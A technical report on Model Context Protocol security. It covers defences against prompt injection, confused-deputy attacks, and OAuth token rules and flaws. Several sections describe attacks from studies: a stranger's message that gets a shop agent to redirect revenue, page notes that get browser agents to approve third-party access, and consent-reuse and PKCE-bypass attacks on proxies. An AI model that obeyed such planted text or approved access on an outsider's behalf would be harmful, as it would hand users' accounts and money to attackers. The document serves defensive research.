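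The agent keeps its full functionality within the one repository, as Invariant Labs writes, but it can't do tasks that need two, such as copying a fix from one project to another. Neither Invariant Labs nor Meta gives figures for lost tasks. The closest measurement is from Maloyan and Namiot, who found that blocking all transfers between servers stopped agents from completing about a third of the tasks they had completed before. The Rule of Two should prevent fewer tasks because it allows many transfers, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

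The rule is hard to apply when users can combine tools freely, because someone has to know which properties each tool has. A company that builds its own email assistant can work this out once, but an MCP user has to do it again whenever they connect another server, and may not realise that a tool for fetching web pages can also send data out. Meta suggests that tools could declare their properties through MCP so that a host could allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval, but MCP's maintainers have yet to decide whether such declarations are binding.

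Disconnecting a web tool does not remove what the agent has already read, which is why Meta requires a fresh context for a new session. An agent may instead switch from one permitted pair of properties to another if the change breaks the attack. For example, it could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But files outlast a session, so if an agent saves a web page to disk on Monday, an agent that reads "trusted" local files on Tuesday may take in the attacker's text. Meta's example of an internal coding agent deals with this by filtering data by author, which requires reliable records of who wrote what.

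### Analysing flows before deployment

A company can also check for dangerous combinations of tools before it lets an agent use them. Zha and colleagues suggest that marketplaces and security teams run SCAN-MCP when they admit or update a server. Invariant Labs sells an analyser that found the GitHub flow.

Such analysis does not reduce the number of tasks an agent completes until someone acts on it by removing or restricting a tool. Testing can confirm that a reported chain is dangerous, but a report that lists no chains does not prove that none exist. When Zha and colleagues switched off some of SCAN-MCP's filters, the program found eight more genuine chains in the sample, along with many false alarms. The normal version had therefore missed at least 8 of 27. Of the four other methods they tried on the same servers, three found no chains. The fourth, a language model that read the code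 without SCAN-MCP's other steps, found six.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to comparing tools across several servers. Zha and colleagues report that each pair of tools costs about $0.0004 and takes less than half a second to compare. A user with ten servers of average size would have about 90 tools, or 8,010 ordered pairs, so comparing them all would cost a little over $3 and take about an hour. Examining longer chains of tools would add to both figures.

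The information needed to analyze chains across servers is missing. SCAN-MCP needs the source code, which the maker of a remote server may not publish. Data can also pass between servers without any trace in their code, such as through the conversation, which is one reason Zha and colleagues leave these chains to future work. Marketplaces cannot supply the missing information because they handle servers before anyone has combined them. Only the host has the full list of servers a user has connected, so the analysis would have to run there, and run again whenever the user adds a server or a server's tools change.

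### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets an agent hold a dangerous combination of tools but restricts what may pass between them. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models with different privileges. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts of CaMeL fit together.

Suppose a user asks her agent to email the notes from today's meeting to a colleague. The privileged model receives her request but none of the outside data. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, looks up the colleague's address and sends the email. If the task requires reading the notes, for example to pick out the decisions, the program passes them to the quarantined model, which cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

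An instruction in the notes cannot add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the notes. It could still corrupt a value, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and these records, and allows or denies the call. A policy might require email addresses to come from the user's contacts, and would then deny a call that used an address from the notes.

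With this design, text from outsiders cannot determine which tools the agent calls, and data cannot go where the policy forbids, even if no model recognises the attack. The design does not ensure that the notes are true or that the policy forbids the right things.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, one of the two test sets from which Maloyan and Namiot took scenarios, "while maintaining comparable task performance", which leaves room for some loss of usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects this loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which implies that some remained in October 2026. Some loss is built into the design. If the user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the privileged model cannot plan the steps without knowing what the email says.

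Both 2026 papers extend the design. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen, with the aim of checking a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL to several agents that work together. Messages between agents are hard for any such design to handle, because the same message can contain both a request that the receiving agent should carry out and text from a stranger that its planner should never see.

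An open protocol also weakens CaMeL's assumption that tool descriptions can be trusted. The privileged model needs these descriptions to write a program. In a closed product the developer writes them, but in MCP each server supplies its own. A hostile server can therefore use its descriptions to reach the one model that CaMeL is meant to protect, much as the trivia tool did in the WhatsApp demonstration. A host could use only reviewed descriptions or write its own, but then users could no longer use a new server as soon as they connect it.

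Policies raise a similar problem. A developer who knows every tool can write a rule for each, but a host that connects to an unfamiliar tool needs a default. If the host blocks every call that has no rule, new servers will be of little use. If it allows those calls, the guarantee about data no longer covers them.

The records of where data came from also depend on what servers disclose. A host can record that a value came from the calendar server, but it cannot determine whether the user or a stranger wrote a particular event unless the server supplies that information. Krakauer and Schaad found that MCP does not carry such labels. To be safe, a host would have to treat every event in the calendar as if a stranger had written it. Its policy might then stop the agent from sending an invitation to an address that the user had typed into her own calendar.

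## Two problems called the confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone who lacks that authority gets it to act for them. An agent that follows a stranger's note and sends a user's invitations to an address in it is one example. Writers on MCP use the term for two different failures: a server fails to track which client the user approved, or a model treats a stranger's text as the user's wishes.

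### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

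The code had been correct when written, and the obvious patches did not work well. The compiler could refuse to write customers' output to any file in its own directory, but some people had good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare let the compiler specify whether it was opening a file on its own authority or the customer's, but soon found that other programs needed more than two kinds of authority.

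Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. A file's name identifies the file but does not show that the person who supplied the name may use it. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on.

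### A server that stands in for many clients

Many MCP servers pass requests to an existing outside service, such as a calendar company's. The documentation calls these proxy servers. Under OAuth, the outside service recognises each program by a client ID. MCP clients connect to servers their makers have never heard of, so they often need to obtain an ID when they connect, through dynamic client registration. Existing services rarely allow this. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 authorisation servers supported it. A proxy therefore registers once with the outside service, under one fixed ID, and issues its own IDs to MCP clients.

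Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists four conditions that together make an attack possible:

- The proxy uses a fixed client ID with the outside service.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically.
- The outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember that she has consented to that ID.
- The proxy does not get her consent for each client before sending her to the outside service.

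Suppose a user connects her chat program to her calendar through such a proxy and approves the connection on the calendar company's consent page. Later, a stranger registers a client with the same proxy and persuades her to open a link that requests access for that client. Because her browser still has the calendar company's cookie and the request carries the same ID as before, the company skips the consent page. The proxy then sends the stranger's client a code that it can exchange for an access token. The stranger can now use her calendar through the proxy, although the user never approved the stranger's client.

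The cookie accurately records that she consented to the proxy. But she meant to approve only one client, and the calendar company recorded her consent under an ID that covers all the proxy's clients. Like the name of the billing file, the ID does not show whose request the proxy is carrying out.

The proxy has the missing information, because it gave each client a separate ID. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (revision 2026-07-28) therefore requires a proxy with a fixed ID to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before it contacts the outside service. The proxy keeps a list of the clients each user has approved. The stranger's client is not on her list, so the proxy shows her a page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The proxy must also check that the browser completing the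 connection is the one in which the user approved the client, or someone else's approval could count as hers.

Developers can test both checks but do not always build them correctly. Obsidian Security found that the payment company Square had a consent page on its server but did not effectively tie the approval to the browser, so one click could expose a merchant's account. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, needed fixes for two confused-deputy flaws. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes the first, which version 2.13.0 fixed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes the second, in which the proxy did not properly verify consent when the user returned from GitHub. Version 3.2.0 fixed it.

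Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that 81 of the 119 servers they could test were proxies to another service. On 72 of the 119, the consent page did not show where the code would be sent. The researchers chose only servers with dynamic registration and did not count reused consent as a separate flaw, so the study does not establish how many proxies meet all four conditions. Revision 2026-07-28 deprecates dynamic registration, which should make the second condition less common, but proxies that still support dynamic registration remain exposed.

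### Forwarding the client's token

A proxy could forward the client's token to the outside service instead of having its own credentials for that service. In token passthrough, a server accepts a token and forwards it unchanged, without checking that the server itself is the token's audience (the service the token was issued for).

This looks a little like Hardy's remedy, because the request carries the requester's own authority. But a capability in Hardy's sense gives access to one particular file, while an access token usually lets whoever holds it make any request its scopes allow.

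MCP forbids token passthrough, and the guidance gives several reasons:

- The outside service may trust the request as the MCP server's own, or assume that the server has already checked the token. This is the confused deputy again.
- Clients with a token that works at the outside service can go there directly and avoid the server's rate limits and monitoring.
- The server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the outside service's logs may show the wrong source for a request.
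- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use it at the others.
- A server that starts as a simple relay may need its own security controls later, which are easier to add if the tokens were always separate.

Obsidian Security found the second problem in a server it does not name. An attacker who took over a user's account there could bypass the MCP server and use the company's internal interface.

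Under the current rules, a server that calls an outside service needs a separate token from that service. Obsidian Security cites the ban on token passthrough as one reason so many servers became OAuth clients with a shared ID. A developer who stops forwarding tokens may therefore create the first of the four conditions, and also has to add consent for each client.

### When the model is the deputy

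The confused deputy can be a proxy that misapplies credentials, or a model that follows the wrong instructions even when all the credentials are in order. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the second case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Suppose a shop owner's agent reads incoming messages and can change the bank account that receives the shop's revenue. A stranger sends a message that presents a switch to a new account as a routine finance update, and the agent makes the switch.

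| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the access token genuine and still valid? | Yes |
| Was it issued for this payment server? | Yes |
| Did the owner approve this client? | Yes |
| Do the token's scopes allow changes to the account? | Yes |
| Is the account number in the right format? | Yes |

The shop's takings go to the stranger. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) tested a similar trick on two low-cost models with simulated payments, and both attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials. The paper also examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as the account number, are allowed.

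This kind of confusion can also undo the fix for proxies, a consent page for each client, because the agent may approve the request itself. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as agents working in the user's own browser. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but a note on the page led the agent to a consent screen, where it approved a third party's access to the user's account. In the other, the agent registered an outsider's web address to receive the account's billing events. The unwanted action went through in all 73 attack runs and in none of the 92 runs with a harmless note.

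Even when Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. Hossen's test service required no login or further confirmation, so real services might stop some of these attacks.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" only for cases where the user lacks permission. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and the agent fetches them with its own access to the personnel database. The agent should have used the employee's permissions, so this is a confusion about credentials. Using the user's permissions would not help the shop owner, who is entitled to change the account.

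### Can credentials solve the second problem?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed but that language models are "inherently confusable". Krakauer and Schaad likewise argue that Hardy's compiler was a deterministic system with a deterministic fix, and that a model has no equivalent fix.

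The usual credential checks let a proxy distinguish the user's client from the stranger's, because the two clients have different IDs. The shop's payment server receives the same token whether the owner or the stranger prompted the change, so those checks can't distinguish the two cases.

Supporters of capabilities can reply that the agent should not have had such a broad token. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that agents carry capabilities made for one task, each specifying the resource, the operation, any limits on values and an expiry time. An agent that hands work to another should pass on no more authority than the user intended. If the shop's agent could only answer messages, or switch to one account the owner had named, the stranger's message could not redirect the money.

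Hossen tested a version of this idea. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises, such as a particular client's access to a particular account, and it rejects everything else. The agents were as easy to mislead as before and sent the unwanted request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one. It allowed the action in the 73 control runs where the task did name it. Hardy's remedy can work even when the deputy is a language model, as long as the service has an accurate list.

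Such a list is easy to write when the user names the exact thing she wants, as the compiler's customers did with their output files. But many people want an agent to choose for them. In Hossen's billing scenario, the user asks the agent to complete whatever setup tasks a guide lists, without giving a web address, so the list is empty. This stops the attacker, but it would also stop the agent from registering a legitimate address it found in a guide.

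In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) try to leave the agent more freedom. Their system sits between the agent and its MCP servers and issues a signed capability for each approved call. In their banking example, the capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. They acknowledge that narrow authority is not enough, since a payment to a stranger can look like any other payment, so the system also checks whether a trusted source supports sensitive values such as the recipient.

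| Test set | Model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% |

Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the remaining attacks were meant only to produce a misleading written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used values the policy did not protect or came from fields it had not labelled.

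These are large reductions, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies for tools and tasks they knew, ran each test once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. As with CaMeL, a host that connects to an unfamiliar server would have no policy ready.

A model could write the policy instead, as in Progent, an earlier system. In the same comparison on AgentDojo, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap. But under attack its agents completed only 59.6% of their tasks, compared with 74.9% for AgentCap, because its policies often blocked legitimate values that the model had not anticipated. Mellafe Zuvic objects to model-written policies because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the policy. The objection is weaker if the model writes the policy from the user's request alone, before it reads anything from outside.

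A policy for the whole task also fails when the attack needs the same authority as the task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes coding agents that need permission to change a program to repair it, and an attacker wants that same permission. It proposes dividing the authority among several smaller agents, so that an agent that reads an outsider's text doesn't need permission to change the program. This gives less protection if a single agent has to do both.

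David C mentions a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The shop's agent would lose the payout tool as soon as it opened the stranger's message. Ordinary software could enforce this, but the agent could then do little with customers' messages beyond what the customers could do themselves.

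Narrow authority also limits the damage from a confused proxy. If the user has allowed the proxy to read only her free and busy times, a stranger who reuses her consent cannot read or delete her appointments. The proxy still needs consent for each client, because the stranger should not see even her free and busy times. Narrow authority still leaves a confused model with the choices its task requires. An agent with a capability to pay one supplier once could still pay an amount suggested in a stranger's message, unless the capability also fixes the amount.

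## How access tokens are issued and checked in MCP

MCP's authorisation rules do not go as far as fixing an amount or a payee. They rely on access tokens, so it matters a great deal who can get a token and where it works. The rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth that divides the work among four parties:

- The user owns the account and decides who may use it.
- The client is the program that wants access. In MCP, this is the MCP client.
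- The authorisation server logs the user in, asks for her consent and issues tokens.
- The resource server accepts tokens and provides data or actions in return. In MCP, this is the MCP server.

The first authorisation rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), added in March 2025, had MCP servers log users in and issue tokens themselves. In June 2025, Parecki (2025), who co-writes OAuth standards, announced that a separate authorisation server would do both. A developer building a calendar server, for example, can now leave logins to specialists, and a company can use the authorisation server it already has.

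### From a refused request to a working token

Suppose a user adds a remote calendar server to her chat program. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes what happens next under revision 2026-07-28. The client sends a request without a token, and the calendar server refuses it. The client then fetches a document from the calendar server that lists one or more authorisation servers. It chooses one and fetches that server's own description, which gives the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens.

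Each authorisation server has an identifying web address, called its issuer. *Authorization Server Discovery* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the client to reject an authorisation server's description if the issuer it lists differs from the address the client used to find it. Otherwise an attacker could publish a description on their own site under an honest company's name. A hostile MCP server can still list a hostile authorisation server that gives its true address, so passing the check does not make an authorisation server trustworthy.

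The client identifies itself with a client ID. For each ID, the authorisation server has a list of redirect addresses to which it may send its reply, and it must check that the address in every request exactly matches one on the list. This stops an attacker from altering a genuine client's request so that the reply goes to the attacker.

The client now opens the login page in the user's browser. If she approves the connection, the reply that comes back through the browser contains a code, which the client exchanges for a token in a separate, direct request. Another program on her computer might intercept the code on the way. MCP therefore requires clients to use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which ties the code to whoever asked for it:

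1. The client generates a random secret.
2. It sends a hash of the secret with the login request. An eavesdropper cannot work out the secret from the hash.
3. It sends the secret itself when it redeems the code.
4. The authorisation server hashes the secret and issues a token only if the two hashes match.

Model Context Protocol (revision 2026-07-28) requires the client to stop if the authorisation server does not advertise support for PKCE. PKCE protects an authorisation code only when an honest client started the request. If an attacker starts the request and persuades the user to approve it, the attacker already knows the secret needed to exchange the code for a token.

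The client must name the MCP server that the token is for in both the login request and the token request. According to the Model Context Protocol's June 2025 changelog, this requirement is meant to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Without it, a malicious server could list an honest company's authorisation server as its own, and the client would then get a token that worked at the honest company and send it to the malicious server. If the client names the server it is connecting to, the authorisation server can refuse the request or issue a token that works only at that server.

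A client that deals with many authorisation servers can also confuse them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker runs one authorisation server and arranges for the user to log in at an honest one. The client treats the code as coming from the attacker's server and sends it there. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client sends the secret along with the code. Since July 2026, the client has had to record the expected issuer before it opens the browser and compare it with any issuer named in the reply. If the two differ at all, even by a trailing slash, the client must not redeem the code.

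This check depends on authorisation servers naming themselves in their replies, which the rules recommend but do not require. If a server does not name itself and has not advertised that it will, the client goes ahead without the check, and the hole that Model Context Protocol's release announcement describes as closed remains open. The maintainers expect to require servers to name themselves in a later revision.

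The client sends the access token in a header with every request, never in the web address, which many systems log. Authorisation servers should issue short-lived access tokens to limit what a thief can do with one. They may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token without another login. Programs on a user's own machine cannot reliably keep a long-term secret, so the authorisation server must rotate their refresh tokens, replacing each one when the program uses it.

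Finally, the calendar server must confirm on each request that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server.

### A calendar token at the payroll server

The audience check matters most when several MCP servers trust the same authorisation server. Suppose the user's employer runs a calendar server and a payroll server, and one authorisation server issues tokens for both. The client's calendar token might contain the following:

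| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The employer's authorisation server |
| User | Her staff account |
| Audience | The calendar server |
| Scope | `read` |
| Expiry | One hour from now |

An attacker who breaks into the calendar server can copy this token and present it to the payroll server. The token has a genuine signature from the right issuer, names a real employee and has not expired. The payroll server may also use a scope called `read`. Only the token's audience is wrong, so the payroll server must check the audience and reject the token. If it skipped this check, the attacker could read the employee's salary. More specific scope names would also help, but the teams behind the two servers may not have coordinated them.

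Suppose the payroll server gets its data from an outside payroll company with its own authorisation server. The chat program's token is for the payroll server, so the payroll company should reject it, just as the payroll server rejected the calendar token. MCP also forbids the payroll server to forward that token, so the server has to become a client of the payroll company and get a second one. The chat program never holds the second token, so a thief who steals the first from the user's laptop can use only the tools that the payroll server offers and cannot go directly to the payroll company.

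The MCP server must also record which second token belongs to which user. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which servers commonly reused stored authorisation no matter who was calling.

Developers sometimes make these checks too lax and sometimes too strict. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes servers that forwarded tokens without verifying them, and others that rejected requests because the token's audience did not match. In one public project, a mismatch in the token's contents blocked legitimate requests, a problem that may tempt developers to loosen the check.

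The audience check also depends on the authorisation server. The client must name the MCP server it wants the token for, even if the authorisation server does not support this. In that case the token may carry no audience, and the MCP server must confirm in another way that the token was meant for it, or reject it.

### When the client and the authorisation server have never met

All of this assumes that the authorisation server recognises the client ID. In closed enterprise software, a developer registers the program with each service in advance. An open protocol has too many pairs of clients and authorisation servers for that. A hundred clients and a thousand authorisation servers would need 100,000 registrations, and according to Model Context Protocol's blog, registering every client with every one of them is impossible. Apps that connect to self-hosted WordPress sites and Mastodon servers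 have the same problem, according to slides presented at the IETF, the body that sets many internet standards.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows three methods:

| Method | How the client gets an ID | What the authorisation server relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | The developer or user registers the client and stores the ID | An existing relationship |
| Client metadata document | The client uses a web address it controls as its ID | Control of that web address |
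| Dynamic registration (deprecated) | The client sends its details when it connects and receives a new ID | The client's own claims |

Clients should try the methods in that order, and ask the user to enter an ID if none of them works.

Dynamic registration solved the problem of scale by letting anyone register. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* describes how this forced the company's own authorisation server to keep a database that could grow without limit and to trust details that clients supplied about themselves. Open registration also creates a security risk. Zhou and colleagues found that 114 of 119 servers they tested let an anonymous attacker register any redirect address. The attacker could then send a user a link to a real login page and, if the user approved the request, receive the authorisation code. Seven of the nine vulnerability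 identifiers the researchers obtained were for this flaw.

Revision 2026-07-28 deprecates dynamic registration in favour of metadata documents. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, define these in a draft standard. The maker of a chat program publishes a short document at a secure web address, with the program's name and redirect addresses, and the program gives that web address as its client ID. The authorisation server fetches the document and checks that:

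- the ID inside the document matches the web address exactly;
- the redirect address in the request is on the document's list;
- the document is in the right format and has the required fields.

The authorisation server may also have a policy on which domains to accept. The original MCP proposal for metadata documents distinguishes open servers, which accept any client with a secure web address, from protected servers, which accept only trusted domains or specific clients.

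Using a web address as a client's ID proves that whoever controls the domain published the document. An attacker who puts a well-known chat program's address in a request cannot have the authorisation code sent to their own website, because that website is not on the document's list. The same ID works at every authorisation server, unlike IDs from the other two methods. Since July 2026, clients have had to store any credentials that came with those other IDs under the issuer's name and use them only with that issuer. Otherwise, an MCP server could change its listed authorisation server and lead the client to reveal its credentials to the new one.

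The web address does not prove that the domain's owner is honest. An attacker can buy a domain, publish a valid document and give the program a reassuring name. An open server will accept this client, just as it would accept one that registered dynamically. Zhou and colleagues recommend metadata documents as a remedy for malicious registration, but the documents help less than that suggests. They give the user or a domain policy a real domain to assess, and one of them must still decide whether to trust it.

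The web address also does not prove which program on the user's computer is asking. A desktop program usually receives its code at `localhost`, which refers to the user's own machine. A malicious program on that machine can give the genuine program's client ID and wait for the code at the same kind of address. The Model Context Protocol specification states that metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves. It requires authorisation servers to display the host name of the redirect address clearly, and recommends an extra warning when the only redirect addresses are local. A client that runs on its maker's own web servers can hold a private key and use it to prove its identity.

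Metadata documents also create a new risk for the authorisation server, which has to fetch a web address that a stranger supplied. If the address points to a private page inside the company's network, the authorisation server may reach it even though the stranger could not.

### The rules by revision

| Revision | Authorisation rules |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No authorisation framework |
| 2025-03-26 | First framework, based on OAuth 2.1; clients must use PKCE; dynamic registration recommended |
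| 2025-06-18 | MCP servers become resource servers and must point to their authorisation server; clients must name the target server; servers must check the audience |
| 2025-11-25 | Metadata documents recommended and dynamic registration now merely optional; clients can request further scopes when they need them; support for discovery through OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check the issuer if the reply names one; credentials tied to their issuer; dynamic registration deprecated; protocol sessions removed |

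The June 2025 revision changed how tokens work the most, by separating the server that issues a token from the server that accepts it and tying each token to one destination. The authorisation entries in MCP's November 2025 changelog mostly concern how clients find authorisation servers and identify themselves to them. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorisation in the latest revision and notes that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. This is reassuring because engineers have used the same checks elsewhere for years, but OAuth deployments are still not reliable. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers in which 97 had no defence against at least one known threat.

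### The NSA's criticisms after the July revision

Two months before the July revision, the NSA criticised how MCP handled tokens and sessions. The revision answers some of its points.

| Criticism from May 2026 | Position under revision 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|
| Authorisation is optional | Unchanged |
| Attackers can hijack sessions | The protocol no longer has sessions, though a server must still protect any identifiers it creates |
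| MCP does not manage the life of a token | More guidance on refresh tokens, but no new rule on revoking tokens |
| Attackers can replay messages | Partly answered |
| MCP does not stop a request from taking effect twice | Still up to each server |

Revision 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol required servers to reject expired tokens and authorisation servers to rotate refresh tokens for clients that cannot store a secret securely. The NSA cited this revision but wrote that the core specification did not mandate any token lifecycle management, which was too strong a criticism. The revision only recommended short-lived access tokens, and that has not changed.

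The July revision added replay protection for calls in which the server has to ask for more input. In these calls, the server can give the client data to return with the answer. According to *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), the server must protect this data against tampering if it affects authorisation, and must accept it only once if the operation may happen only once. The access token is still a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it until it expires.

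The risk of a request taking effect twice may have grown. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a client can no longer resume a response after the connection breaks and must send the call again as a new request with a new identifier. If a payroll server had already made a payment when the connection broke, it could make the payment again unless its developer had added a check for duplicates.

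### How many servers require a token

Three sources from 2026 estimate how many public servers let anyone in:

| Source | Servers examined | Share without authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% |
| Bloomberry | 1,412 servers run by companies | 38.7% |
| *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* | Servers outside the hosting platform Smithery | 35% |

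Zhou and colleagues found servers through two search engines for internet-connected machines and confirmed each one by contacting it. Of these servers, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or key. Bloomberry (2026) counted servers up to February. The 35% in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) is only seven servers, so its agreement with the other two sources adds little evidence.

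Leaving a server open can be reasonable, since a public weather service, for example, may have nothing to protect. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, which gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

The hosting company's choices may matter more than the developer's. None of the servers on Smithery allowed access without a token, because Smithery puts its own authorisation server in front of everything it hosts, whether or not the developer chose to require authentication.

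Using OAuth does not mean following its rules. In the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, they confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in every server:

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Accepts any redirect address from an anonymous registrant | 114 |
| Accepts requests without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
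| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Accepts the same code twice | 6 |

The PKCE figure is serious because a client that uses PKCE correctly is still exposed if the authorisation server doesn't enforce it. An attacker can write a login link that leaves PKCE out, and then needs only the authorisation code. Zhou and colleagues found a document-editing service that accepted such links and also accepted altered redirect addresses, so an attacker could take over a user's account after a single approval from her. In the earlier study of 100 OAuth providers, PKCE could be bypassed at 43% of those that supported it, and the MCP figure is worse.

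The finding that every server had a flaw should be treated with more caution. The researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration and excluded 316 that they couldn't test because of strict company access controls. Those servers were probably among the better protected. The most common flaw is also almost inherent in open registration, because if anyone may register a client, anyone may register one with an unfamiliar redirect address. Apart from that flaw, the problems with PKCE and redirect addresses are still common enough to matter.

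Theft of tokens from the servers themselves appears to be a smaller problem. *Exposed by Design* reports exposed tokens on 18 of the 414 running servers audited in July 2026 (about 4%).

None of these studies measures compliance with the July revision, because it was too recent. On the day of its release, Anthropic was still rolling out support across its own products. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) describes tests of whether different makers' products work together using OAuth 2.1, metadata documents and Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets a company control its employees' connections centrally. Such tests may show that products that follow the protocol can connect, but an authorisation server can pass them and still accept a request without PKCE.

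### What a valid token leaves open

Authorisation is optional in MCP under both the June 2025 and July 2026 rules, although *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* describes OAuth 2.1 as mandatory for hosted servers since June 2025. Remote servers that support authorisation "should" follow the rules, and the requirements about PKCE and audiences apply only to servers that do. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* points out that a server built for a private network becomes open to outside callers if someone exposes it to the internet without adding authentication.

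MCP's token rules do not cover local servers. A server that runs on the user's machine through stdio should instead take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings it receives when it starts. Such a credential may be an ordinary password or key for an outside service, with no audience or expiry date, and any program that can read the settings can copy it.

For remote servers, a token's scopes determine what it can access. A token as broad as the GitHub server's, which reached both private and public repositories, can still pass every check in the flow. The service's designers define the scopes, and a client connecting to an unfamiliar server has little basis for choosing among them. Under MCP's rules, the client should request the scopes that the server names when it refuses the first request. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published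 list. That list is meant to cover only basic functions, but the server's author writes it and could include more.

Scopes can also grow during use. For example, a client may have a token for reading events when the user asks for a booking. The calendar server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. The user may get a chance to refuse this request. But the step-up rules include no step for narrowing the token again, so after one booking the agent may be able to change the calendar for as long as the client can renew its access.

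Each request to an MCP server can include the client's name and version, but *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* points out that this information is only descriptive and does not authenticate the client. If a server gave extra privileges to a trusted chat program based on its name, any program that used the same name would get them too.

Even a narrowly scoped token from a genuine client does not show why the agent made a call. The shop owner's agent, for example, made its call because it obeyed a stranger's message. The only user decision the token reflects is her approval of the connection, perhaps weeks earlier.

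## User consent and organisational policy as sources of permission

Approving a connection is one of three acts that writers on MCP call consent:

- Connecting a server: the user adds a calendar server to her chat program, and its tool descriptions start reaching the model.
- Granting access to an account: on the calendar company's login page, she lets the chat program read or change her events.
- Approving a call: the host shows her one tool call, such as an invitation to a colleague, and she allows or refuses it.

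Consent to one kind of access or action does not imply consent to another. A user who connects a calendar server to her chat program has not yet agreed to let the program see her events, and letting it create events does not mean she has asked for any particular event.

### The specification's principles

Under revision 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol, users must "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", and hosts must get consent before they expose a user's data to a server. The overview for revision 2026-07-28 keeps these principles and the rule that hosts must get explicit consent before invoking any tool.

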